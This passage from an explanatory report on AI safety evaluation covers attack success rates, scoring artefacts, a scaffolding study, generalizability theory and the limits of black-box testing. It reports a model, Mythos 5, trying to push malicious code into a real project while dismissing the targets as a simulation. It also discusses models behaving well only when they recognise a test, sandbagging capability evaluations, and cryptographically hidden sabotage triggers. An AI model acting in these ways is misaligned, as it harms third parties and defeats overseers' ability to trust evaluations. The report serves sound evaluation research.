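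Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young admit that their case is preliminary and that the question is still open. A questionnaire can also be useful without resembling the real situation. If cautious answers reliably went with cautious conduct, testers could use the answers to predict conduct, as doctors use questionnaires about habits. The questionnaire's author has to show that correlation, and the results from Contreras make it unwise to assume it.

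AISI's follow-up to its July incident gives some direct evidence on agents. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, though no harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation, ran the model in it, and questioned the model about the limits of the task. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

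Those answers would have counted as safe on a questionnaire. They are still useful because they show that the model could recognise the harm, which rules out ignorance as the explanation for its behaviour. But a direct question draws attention to the harm in a way that a long task doesn't. While working, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation, so it may have been acting on a different view of the situation from the one it gave when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

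### Attack success rates as estimates

Testers also measure how a system behaves when somebody is trying to make it misbehave. The usual figure is the attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat as an estimate of an underlying probability. To say which probability, the tester has to specify four things:

- **Success criteria:** which replies count as harmful.
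- **Goal distribution:** the range of harmful requests that the test stands for, and how common each kind is.
- **Conditions:** the attacker's access, knowledge and resources.
- **Aggregation:** how the results of separate attempts combine into one result for each goal.

How attempts are aggregated can change the reported figure more than anything about the system does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, as with Access@k. With p = 5%, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds 92% of the time, so reports of 5% and 92% could describe the same system.

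Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known paper had compared two attack methods on unequal terms. It reported success rates of 89% for the first, which had 392 replies per request to choose from, and 31% for the second, which had only one. They compare this to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three. They also asked one model a set of harmful requests 50 times each, without any attack method, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of them. The best method in a published comparison had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, but much of the apparent power of such methods may come from repetition.

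As with Access@k, the average of p isn't enough to convert one kind of rate into the other. Here are two invented systems:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A: 5% chance on every goal | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| System B: certain on 10% of goals, impossible on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

System A looks safer if the attacker gets one attempt and much more dangerous if the attacker gets 50. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2 models. When the sampling settings changed, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% in most cases, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose because more goals went from practically impossible to unlikely.

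The right number of attempts, K, depends on the claim. K can be small for a service that blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests, but should be very large for a model that anybody can download and run. Real attempts are rarely independent, so testers should measure success after K attempts where they can, instead of calculating it from a single attempt.

The test requests need checking as well. One published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?", which breaks no reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests on political activities. A system that answers the other nine has done little or nothing wrong, but its attack success rate goes up.

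A judge that makes different kinds of errors on two systems also distorts these rates, even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured rate is 60% for the system where most of the errors are false alarms and 46% for the one where most are missed harmful replies.

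None of this matters to a tester who only wants to know whether an attack is possible, since one real success settles that.

### When incapability looks like safety

A low rate of harmful replies can mean that the system declines to cause harm or that it isn't able to. The two combine as

rate of harm = share of harmful requests it attempts × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose Model C attempts 90% of harmful requests and succeeds at 10% of those attempts, while Model D attempts 10% and succeeds at 90%. Both complete 9% of harmful requests. If a better scaffold or an upgrade raised Model C's success rate to 90%, its completion rate would rise to 81%, while Model D's could not exceed 10% unless it became willing to attempt more requests. The original 9% was accurate for both models, but for Model C it was evidence of weak capability rather than restraint.

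Many scoring rules hide this difference. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five safety and bias benchmarks on 26 small models. A common rule gives 1 for a refusal, 0 for a harmful reply and 0.5 for anything in between, including gibberish. A model that produced only gibberish would score 0.5, while a fluent model that refused 40% of the requests and complied with the rest would score 0.4.

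On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the judge gave the middle mark to 55% of the replies from 16 of the models. On 100 short and obviously unsafe requests, it gave that mark to only 6% of replies. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with the middle mark counted as safe, as harmful, or as something in between, and with it left out. On average, a model's rank varied over a range of 7.4 places on HarmBench and less than one place on the simpler set.

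They propose multiplying the average score by the share of replies that got a clear verdict. This stops gibberish from earning credit, but it gives a model that only produces gibberish a score of 0, the same as a model that complies with every harmful request. They also recommend reporting the share of unclear replies. Publishing the shares of harmful, refusing and unclear replies separately is clearer than combining them into one score.

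A safety test can also make a model look more harmful than it is. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, gave four small models extra training on ordinary tasks. One task was multiple-choice science, where every correct reply was a single letter. Some of the trained models then replied to harmful requests with single letters too. The judge model, Llama Guard, marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a lone "C" gives no help with a dangerous request. After this training, the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for one Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for a larger one. A judge that looked only for harmful content would have counted the same replies as safe, and the training would have seemed to make the models safer.

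In both cases the models had partly lost the ability to answer in sentences, and the scorer still rated their replies as safe or unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the coherence of replies as well as their safety. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format the trained model is meant to use. The questions need to be chosen with the same care, because a Llama model trained on school mathematics became less harmful than the original on one set of safety questions and more harmful on another.

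A tester can pair each harmful request with a harmless one that needs the same skills and a similar form of reply. If a model completes 90% of the harmless tasks and 2% of the harmful ones, it is probably declining the harmful ones. If it completes only 3% of the harmless tasks and the same 2% of the harmful ones, the test provides almost no evidence of what the model would do if it were more capable.

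## An experiment that separates the model from the test conditions

Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one helps to separate a model's willingness from its ability, but both scores still depend on the scaffold, the answer format and the scorer. A tester can measure how much each of these matters by giving the same items to the same models and changing one condition at a time. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026, substantially revised in October) uses this method.

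The idea came from an exercise in late 2024, in which government testing bodies from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran GSM8K on the same model. Each got a different result, according to Gringras's post about the study's early version, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The testing bodies traced the differences to how their programs read the answers and the limits they set on reply length.

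### The design and the predictions

Gringras tested six models available in February 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The items came from four sets:

- **BBQ** (800 items) tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions about short stories. In half of them, the story doesn't settle the question and the right answer is "unknown".
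- **TruthfulQA** (817 items) offers common misconceptions as wrong options.
- **Sycophancy** (500 items) tests whether a model agrees with users to please them. The user states a view, and the model passes if it picks the option that goes against it.
- **XSTest and OR-Bench** (500 items) mix 375 harmless requests that sound dangerous with 125 harmful ones. The model should answer the first kind and refuse the second. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks the replies.

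Each model answered every item in four ways. The first was a direct call with no scaffold. The second was ReAct, which allowed up to five rounds of thinking and acting, with three simple tools. In the third, "multi-agent", another copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise once. In the fourth, "map-reduce", the model split the request into sub-questions, answered each in a separate call, and combined the answers in a final call.

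The experiment produced 62,808 replies, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. Every set-up used the same items, so no scaffold could do better just by getting easier questions. But each scaffold adds its own internal instructions, so the comparison measures the scaffold and its instructions together.

Before collecting the data, Gringras pre-registered the study by publishing a dated plan with the hypotheses, the scoring rules and the main statistical analysis. Pre-registration makes it much harder to present a surprising result as one the researcher had expected. Only one of the four specific predictions held in full, that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy. The prediction that no scaffold would affect TruthfulQA failed badly.

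### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

These are the average results:

| Set-up | Safe replies | Change from direct, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Finding no significant difference between ReAct and a direct call doesn't show that ReAct is as safe. Suppose a small study gets 76 safe replies out of 100 without a scaffold and 72 out of 100 with one. The difference isn't significant, but the 90% interval runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 6, so the scaffold could still be making the model much less safe.

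Equivalence testing assumes that a difference is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, which Gringras set at 2 points. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out both a loss and a gain of 2 points or more. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. The intervals are −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for multi-agent, so both pass. Both effects are also statistically different from zero, so there is probably a real loss, but it is smaller than the margin.

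The result holds only for this mix of benchmarks. Here are the changes on each one, in points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only four of the 12 changes pass the equivalence test: ReAct on the first three benchmarks and multi-agent on the last. The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless on average because its loss on BBQ nearly cancels its gains elsewhere. The average is therefore a poor guide for a company that cares mainly about bias.

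Averaging over models hides even more. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change was close to zero, although both models' scores changed by more than 16 percentage points.

Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in scores and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. With direct calls, models scored about 91% on BBQ and 34% on sycophancy, and the choice between tests that differ this much in difficulty will explain a lot of variation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a developer can ignore the scaffold.

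### Trying other reasonable analyses

A result can also depend on choices made after the data are collected, such as whether to drop replies that the scoring program can't read. To make a specification curve, researchers repeat the analysis under many defensible combinations of such choices and plot all the estimates in order of size. Gringras's main curve combines three choices of benchmarks, three choices of models and two ways of treating unreadable replies, which gives 18 versions of the analysis.

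The estimates are odds ratios. With direct calls, 75.9% of replies were safe, so the odds of a safe reply were about 3.1 to 1. With map-reduce, the odds were about 2.2 to 1. Dividing the map-reduce odds by the direct-call odds gives a ratio of roughly 0.69, or 0.64 after adjusting for model and benchmark. Across the 18 versions, the adjusted ratio ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 and was always significantly below 1. In a larger set of analyses covering five models, 233 of the 256 that included map-reduce showed a significant loss.

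So the map-reduce result doesn't come from one convenient choice of analysis. But the 18 versions reuse most of the same replies, so they are far weaker evidence than 18 replications. The curve also wouldn't reveal a mistake that affects every version, such as a faulty scoring program or a badly written scaffold.

How unreadable replies were counted did change the size of some effects. Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks by 14.7 points if such replies count as unsafe and by 10.7 if they are left out. The first figure is more relevant to a company whose software needs a readable answer, and the second to a researcher who wants to know whether the model's judgement got worse.

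### Where the map-reduce loss came from

Suppose that in a story, Robert and Margaret both ask for help with a new phone, and the question is who found it difficult. The options are "Robert", "Not answerable" and "Margaret". With a direct call, the prompt includes "Not answerable", so the model can decline to name anyone. With map-reduce, the model might first write the sub-question "Who found the phone difficult?" and send it to a separate call without the options. That call may well name someone, and the final call may then choose the matching option.

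Gringras traced what each call received and found the options in half of the sampled prompts that went into the splitting step, but in only 0% to 4% of those that reached the calls answering the sub-questions. The final call still had the whole question. On the BBQ stories that don't give enough information to answer the question, map-reduce raised DeepSeek's rate of biased choices from 2.7% to 28.9%.

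If the missing options caused the loss, restoring them should undo it. The study's early version tested this on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items for some models and more items for others. Opus 4.6 scored 89.0% with direct calls, 75.0% with map-reduce, and 87.5% with map-reduce when the options were restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered 12.5 of the 14 lost points, or 89%. Across the four models with substantial losses, recovery ranged from 40% to 89%.

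This is good evidence that the lost options caused much of the loss on these two benchmarks, but it doesn't show exactly how much. The restored prompts also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction may have helped by itself. The recovery test covered only two of the four benchmarks, so the October revision doesn't divide the overall 7.3-point loss between format and worse reasoning.

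A small comparison also supports this. On 50 BBQ items, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 points with a map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a common toolkit for such software. The LangChain sub-calls could see the original question. The 7.3-point figure therefore describes one rather crude way of splitting up a task, and better-designed software may avoid most of the loss.

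The instructions inside a scaffold also affect scores. In a second experiment on 600 of the same BBQ and TruthfulQA items, Gringras ran three chains that made the same four calls but worded the instructions differently. The neutral chain generally had little effect on BBQ. Strong instructions to check for bias lowered the BBQ score of all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral. Strong instructions to check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points.

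Much of the loss on BBQ came from stories that give enough information to answer the question, where the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. BBQ marks these answers as wrong, and the study counts them as unsafe, but a model that says it can't tell who did something is more overcautious than prejudiced. In the multi-agent scaffold, the critic had instructions to look for bias, which may explain some of that scaffold's loss on BBQ.

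### The same items in two answer formats

The lost options led Gringras to compare answer formats directly. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, each in two set-ups. The last two rows are comparisons that don't measure safety:

| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
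| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

All three safety scores went up without the options, while the MMLU score went down, as expected from the earlier evidence on answer formats. The safety results differ from those for map-reduce, where losing the options lowered BBQ and TruthfulQA scores, because map-reduce still had to end with a letter. In the open-ended test, a model could write that the story doesn't give the answer, and the judge would accept it.

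Changing the format also changed the ranking. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice format, but Opus 4.6 did best in the open-ended format because its score rose by 32.9 points, while GPT-5.2's rose by only 2.9.

The smaller gaps rest on little data. The 5.7-point gap on 30 TruthfulQA questions amounts to fewer than two questions. The test on facts about AI had only ten questions, so if every model got one more right, the score would rise by 10 points. The sycophancy gap is much harder to attribute to a few unusual questions.

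A more serious problem is that the scorer changed along with the format. A program read the letters in the multiple-choice replies, and a judge model marked the open-ended ones. If the judge was lenient, some of the gap would come from the marking. The post argued against this because a lenient judge would also have raised the MMLU and AI-facts scores. That argument has some merit, but the judge's instructions differed between benchmarks, so it could have been strict about facts and lenient about bias. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording a safety judge's instructions without changing their meaning could move the measured rate of harmful replies by more than 20 points. Differences in the judge's instructions could easily produce a gap of 5 points.

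The study therefore shows that two whole protocols, multiple choice with letter extraction and open-ended questions with this judge, give different safety scores for the same models and items. It remains uncertain how much of the difference comes from the models' behavior. Blind human marking, as suggested earlier for wordings, could settle much of this.

### What the scoring program changed

Gringras first marked refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench with a program that searched for keywords, which departed from the registered plan. The later version uses the judge model instead. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35. Like Scott's π, kappa corrects for chance agreement. The judge agreed much better with a second judge, Opus 4.6, with a kappa of 0.86.

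Of five exploratory findings, the keyword program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four:

- It found information leaks in 39.3% of the intermediate calls checked, compared with 4.4% for the judge.
- It made DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests look 14.2 points worse under a scaffold, while the judge found a change of 3.6 points in the other direction.
- It found a 28.6-point fall in one measure of agreement between models, which disappeared completely with the judge.
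- It suggested that models had three distinct patterns of safety behaviour, which largely merged on borderline requests once the judge did the marking.

The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduced refusals of harmless requests, survived with nearly the same size.

Simple multiple-choice marking also went wrong. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, the scoring program looked for a capital letter standing alone, so it scored a reply beginning "I can determine that" as choosing option "I". This produced a 48-point gap between two frameworks, which shrank to 15 points once Gringras corrected the program. In another case, the BBQ prompts left out the answer options, so no model ever chose "unknown". This looked like severe bias until Gringras read the prompts. The specification curve had not revealed either mistake.

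The main BBQ result also changed between versions of the paper. The multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% in the early version to 94.3% in the revision, while the open-ended score stayed the same. This correction reduced the format gap by more than two-thirds, from 16.2 points to 4.8.

### How many formats and items a ranking needs

To decide what to add to a test, a tester needs to know which conditions make the ranking of models unreliable. Generalizability theory, from educational testing, splits the variation in scores into parts due to whatever is being compared and parts due to the test conditions, called facets. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) describes a "G-study", which estimates the size of each part from existing data, and a "D-study", which uses those estimates to predict how reliable other test designs would be.

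For a test that ranks models across several formats and many items, the generalizability coefficient is the reliability formula that Hardy and colleagues used for agents, with formats in place of scaffolds and items in place of tasks:

G = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mf/nf + σ²mi/ni + σ²e/(nf·ni))

Here σ²m is the variance due to lasting differences between models, σ²mf is the variance due to different models doing better on different formats, σ²mi is the equivalent for items, σ²e is the remaining variance, and nf and ni are the numbers of formats and items.

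Suppose the four variances are 0.010, 0.006, 0.020 and 0.15. With 500 items in one format,

G = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.006 + 0.00004 + 0.0003) = 0.61

The leftover variance is by far the largest of the four, but dividing it by 500 makes it tiny. The format term is divided by 1, so it stays at 0.006. Here are some other designs:

| Items | Formats | Replies per model | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.61 |
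| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| 84 | 6 | 504 | 0.87 |

Using ten times as many items barely raises G, and even an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.625. Using six formats raises it to 0.90. The last row has almost the same number of replies as the first, but gives a far more reliable ranking because those replies are spread over six formats.

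*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the customary thresholds for G as 0.70 for decisions about groups and 0.80 for decisions about individuals. In the example, a tester choosing between models would need at least three formats to reach 0.80.

Repeating the same prompt often improves reliability less than varying the prompt and model. In Kishore's simulated example, several models mark learners' written requests so that the texts can be compared. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at about 0.93, but G was only 0.74 when other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable. Five runs with the same prompt and model raised G to 0.78, while four calls split between two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Real data can look different. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which treats both the prompt and the model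 as facets, argues that the choice of prompt contributed little compared with other sources of variation.

G also leaves out any shift that affects all models equally, because such a shift doesn't change their order. If open-ended questions added 10 points to every model's safety score, G would stay the same, but more models would pass a 90% threshold. For absolute standards like this, Kishore recommends the dependability coefficient, which counts shared shifts as error. In the simulated example, it was 0.67 for a single call, below the G of 0.74.

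A test can have a high G and still be invalid. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated judges. Their combined scores reached a G of 0.93 and agreed well with human raters, but the judges still overrated long texts. If every format in a safety test rewards the same irrelevant habit, adding formats will make the ranking more stable without correcting it.

### Reading the study's coefficient

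Gringras calculated G for an overall safety score that averages results across the four benchmarks and four set-ups. The facets are benchmarks and scaffolds, so G doesn't measure the effect of answer format. The calculation covers five models because Gemini had no usable sycophancy results. G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that only a quarter of the variance in the overall scores reflects lasting differences between models. The estimated σ²m is about 0.00069, so those differences have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, compared with about 4.5 points for the error in the overall score. A 3-point lead in such an average would be very weak evidence about which model would do better on other safety benchmarks.

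Most of the error comes from different models doing well on different benchmarks. Gringras predicts that tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the scaffolds to eight would raise G to 0.51, which is still low. The separate scores can still be good. Resisting flattery and avoiding social bias may be different tendencies, and if so, a model's average over the two isn't useful, however well a tester measures each one. For a buyer who cares only about these four benchmarks, the differences between them aren't error, and the relevant coefficient would be higher.

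The interval matters more than the estimate. It ranges from a useless ranking to a very good one, mainly because five models are too few to estimate how much models differ. Without the sycophancy items, G is 0.58. Before the final exclusions, it was 0.00. The post presented that zero as evidence that no overall safety score from these benchmarks has any reliability, but the data never supported that claim. The data also don't support using such a score to approve a model for release, and Gringras now draws this more modest conclusion instead.

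### Other reasons for caution

The study tested bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, which are stand-ins for the risks that worry regulators most. It did not test for help with weapons, hacking skill or deliberate deception. Format may have larger or smaller effects on tests of those risks, although it would be surprising if it affected none of them.

Opus 4.6 was one of the six models tested, and it also helped build the test software. It served as the second judge and carried out some of the audits of the open-ended marking, with no human check. When Gringras reran the scaffold analysis without Opus 4.6's results, the map-reduce loss fell from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained clear, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer significant. The rerun addresses possible bias from Opus 4.6's own scores, but not from any habits it may have built into the software.

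There were also departures from the plan:

- All set-ups had a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, although the plan gave scaffolds 2,048. This may have held some scaffolds back.
- Gringras added the sixth model, Mistral Large 2, after registering the plan.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered 2,000 sycophancy prompts meant for Gemini 3 Pro, so Gringras removed those replies.
- The first "sycophancy" items turned out to be questions about facts, which became the AI-facts comparison. Gringras added the real sycophancy items through an addendum.

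Gringras discloses all of this, which makes the study easier to judge than most. The post said that the format effect had passed 18 falsification tests, all fixed in advance. But the revised paper calls the follow-up checks exploratory and says that nothing establishes that their pass marks were registered beforehand. The map-reduce loss, the missing options and the sycophancy gap are still the most trustworthy results.

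### Related tests and the lack of a replication

No direct replication seems to have appeared. The post calls for one and lists four claims to check, the first being that map-reduce lowers scores on multiple-choice safety benchmarks by about 7 points. It suggests building the test software with a different model, which would also address the worry about Opus 4.6. Starace also pre-registered a comparison of scaffolds, but it measured success at web research, so it can't confirm the safety results.

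*Fake Alignment* (2023) had already found a gap between formats when it compared multiple-choice and open-ended safety questions on 14 models. Several models with a reputation for safety did poorly when the two formats were considered together. The paper proposed a consistency score for how well the results in the two formats match. It argued that models had learned the style of a safe written answer without learning the underlying principle, so they failed when the question took another form. This explanation attributes the gap to the model, while Gringras puts more weight on the measurement. Both explanations can be partly right, and telling them apart again requires the same scorer for both formats.

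Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *SameFact*. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take an action, such as uploading a file. The two versions differ in a single fact that makes the action safe or unsafe, such as whether company policy permits the upload. Six models responded in three ways. They judged whether to allow the action, chose between taking it and stopping, or continued with any action they liked. Each score measures how much the one fact changed the response, so a model that blocks everything scores zero.

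The fact had less influence on free action than on judgement in all six models. The effect fell from 73.2 points on judgement to 42.0 on action for a Qwen model, and from 58.8 to 1.7 for GLM-4.7-Flash. GLM blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions when asked for a verdict, but took the unsafe action 98.3% of the time when free to act. It ranked third of the six models on judgement and last on action.

Lenient grading can't explain these results, because the study recorded verdicts and chosen actions instead of grading written answers. The results support the general point that the form of the response changes safety results and rankings. However, they cover only the first action, before any tool runs, and the "free" condition differed from the others in both framing and available actions, which a follow-up experiment varied separately. Framing the request as a checkpoint decision increased the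 influence of the safety fact in every model, by 8.4 to 29.3 points, but the effect of offering more actions depended on the model. No single correction could therefore convert one kind of score into the other for all models.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extends the concern to tests of hazardous knowledge, where a multiple-choice score may show what a model knows but not whether it would refuse an open-ended request.

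### Three proposals for testers

Gringras proposes that testers report every safety benchmark in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. This takes little extra work and would reveal cases like the sycophancy ranking. But two formats are a small sample. In the worked example above, adding a second format raised G from 0.61 to 0.76, still below the usual standard for choosing between individual models. The comparison is much more useful if people check a sample of the marks in both formats.

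The second proposal is to test any model meant for use as an agent under at least one scaffold that breaks up tasks, as map-reduce does. This makes sense if customers will use such scaffolds. But the comparison with LangChain suggests that a poorly designed scaffold can lose information that a real product would keep, so a bad score might be uninformative about the product. It would be better to test the scaffolds customers are likely to use, and add a deliberately crude one as a stress test.

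The third proposal is to check what reaches each model call, including safety instructions and answer options. The study supports this proposal most strongly, because tracing the calls showed that answer options were missing under map-reduce, and reading the prompts exposed the same fault in the commercial frameworks. The check only requires saving the prompts and having someone read a sample of them before trusting the score, with no new benchmark or judge.

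## What input-output tests cannot establish

A model's rare behaviour is hard to find in a small sample, even if the wording, format and scorer are all sound. Similarly, somebody who reads 50 saved prompts will notice a fault that affects half of them, but will probably miss one that affects one prompt in a thousand.

### How many tests it takes to see a rare behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share ε (epsilon) of the inputs from which a tester samples. The chance that m random inputs all miss the behaviour is (1 − ε)^m, or roughly e^(−mε). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about

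m = ln(20)/ε

Since ln(20) is close to 3, the rule is three divided by the rate:

| Rate of the behaviour | Inputs for a 95% chance | Inputs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

If 3,000 random inputs produce no misbehaviour, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A service that handles 10 million similar requests a day could still give up to about 10,000 bad replies a day.

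The inputs have to be separate random draws. Running 30 prompts 1,000 times each gives 30,000 replies, but if the misbehaviour depends on the input, the tester has had only 30 chances to find it. The scorer also has to recognise the behaviour, and when bad replies are very rare, even a good scorer's flags will mostly be false alarms.

### Behaviour that is rare in tests and common in use

These figures assume that the behaviour is as rare in use as in the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves differently on certain "trigger" inputs, which tests seldom include but users often send. The tester wants to estimate the average harm per input in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error can be as large as

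(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

or larger. The symbols are:

- ε is the largest share of test inputs that can be triggers.
- δ (delta) is the smallest share of inputs in use that can be triggers.
- L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and all others.
- m is the number of test inputs, drawn at random.

The proof compares a model that is safe on every input with one that gives the same replies except on trigger inputs, where it does more harm.

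1. With probability of at least (1 − ε)^m, the test contains no triggers, and the two models produce the same results.
2. The tester then can't tell which model it is. If both were equally likely beforehand, the estimate will be closer to the wrong model's risk at least half the time.
3. The two risks differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side is off by at least δL/2.

The bound is the product of (1 − ε)^m, 1/2 and δL/2. It applies to the average error over the two models, so the error must be at least that large for one of them.

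Suppose δ = 0.2, L = 1, ε = 0.0001 and m = 1,000. The unsafe model gives a harmful reply to every trigger, and triggers make up 20% of what users send, but it passes all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time. The bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045, so the tester's estimate of the harm rate will be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average for one of the two models. The bound can be doubled to about 9 points, because when the results are identical, the errors for the two models must add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2.

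With 30,000 tests, Srivastava's bound falls to 0.0025, but the tester still may not be able to estimate the risk well, because the argument assumes that there are only two possibilities and the tester knows both. A real tester who saw three harmful replies in 30,000 would know that the behaviour exists, but couldn't tell from the results whether triggers make up 0.01% of real use or 20%. Srivastava leaves open whether any method can get as close to the truth as the bound allows.

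### What the worst case leaves out

The bound assumes that the tester has no examples of real use and picks test inputs at random, and that the unsafe model's behaviour on those inputs gives no sign of how it behaves on others. The problems in Srivastava's own examples are much easier to detect. In one, a self-driving car is tested in hardly any snow and then delivered to a customer in a snowy region. A tester who knows where the customers live can test the car in snow, and the car will probably have some trouble on wet or icy roads first.

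Srivastava gives a separate bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε), for testers who choose each input based on earlier replies. With the numbers above, this is about 0.00002, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the first bound. The proof places the triggers at random among all possible inputs so that no clever search can find them, but this also makes them as rare in use as in testing.

Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that are common in use but practically impossible for a tester to find. The people who run the system hold a secret key that produces trigger inputs, and a tester without the key would have to break the cryptography to make one. This shows that black-box testing can't rule out well-designed sabotage, if standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions hold. The result is much weaker evidence about models that nobody has sabotaged, and Srivastava says the bounds don't imply that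 typical trained models behave this way.

Ordinary sampling works well when the test inputs are a random sample of real use. The trigger share is then the same in both, and if it is 20%, 14 inputs are enough for a 95% chance of including one. To estimate the average harm to within t, with a probability of at most η (eta) of missing by more, it is enough to have

m = ln(2/η)/(2t²)

Estimating a rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 740 inputs, whatever happens inside the model. If the sample differs slightly from real use, the extra error is also limited. For example, if 5% of the probability falls on different requests, the estimate shifts by at most 5 points.

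A chatbot's developer can come close to this by replaying past requests exactly as the model received them, including the product's instructions. The model can't distinguish a perfect replay from the original, because the inputs are identical. But past requests don't cover new uses or attacks. Replay also works less well for agents, because once an agent does something that isn't in the record, the tester has to simulate what happens next.

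### When the test itself is the trigger

A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and badly elsewhere. In Srivastava's terms, ε would be close to 0 and δ close to 1, and adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, which would make its low score misleading.

The same test results can support opposite conclusions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the tests after AISI's July incident, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models recognised that they were being evaluated.

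Format makes this harder to study. Benchmark questions tend to have lettered options and a fixed layout, while users write casually. A model that behaves differently on the two may be recognising a test or merely reacting to the layout, as in the earlier comparisons of answer formats. To separate them, the tester has to vary both. Here are invented rates of harmful replies:

| | Signs of a test | Signs of real use |
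|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | 2% | 4% |
| Casual layout | 8% | 10% |

A tester who compared only ordinary benchmark questions (2%) with ordinary chats (10%) might attribute the whole 8-point difference to test recognition. In the full table, layout accounts for 6 of those points and the signs of a test account for 2.

### Crossing format with context

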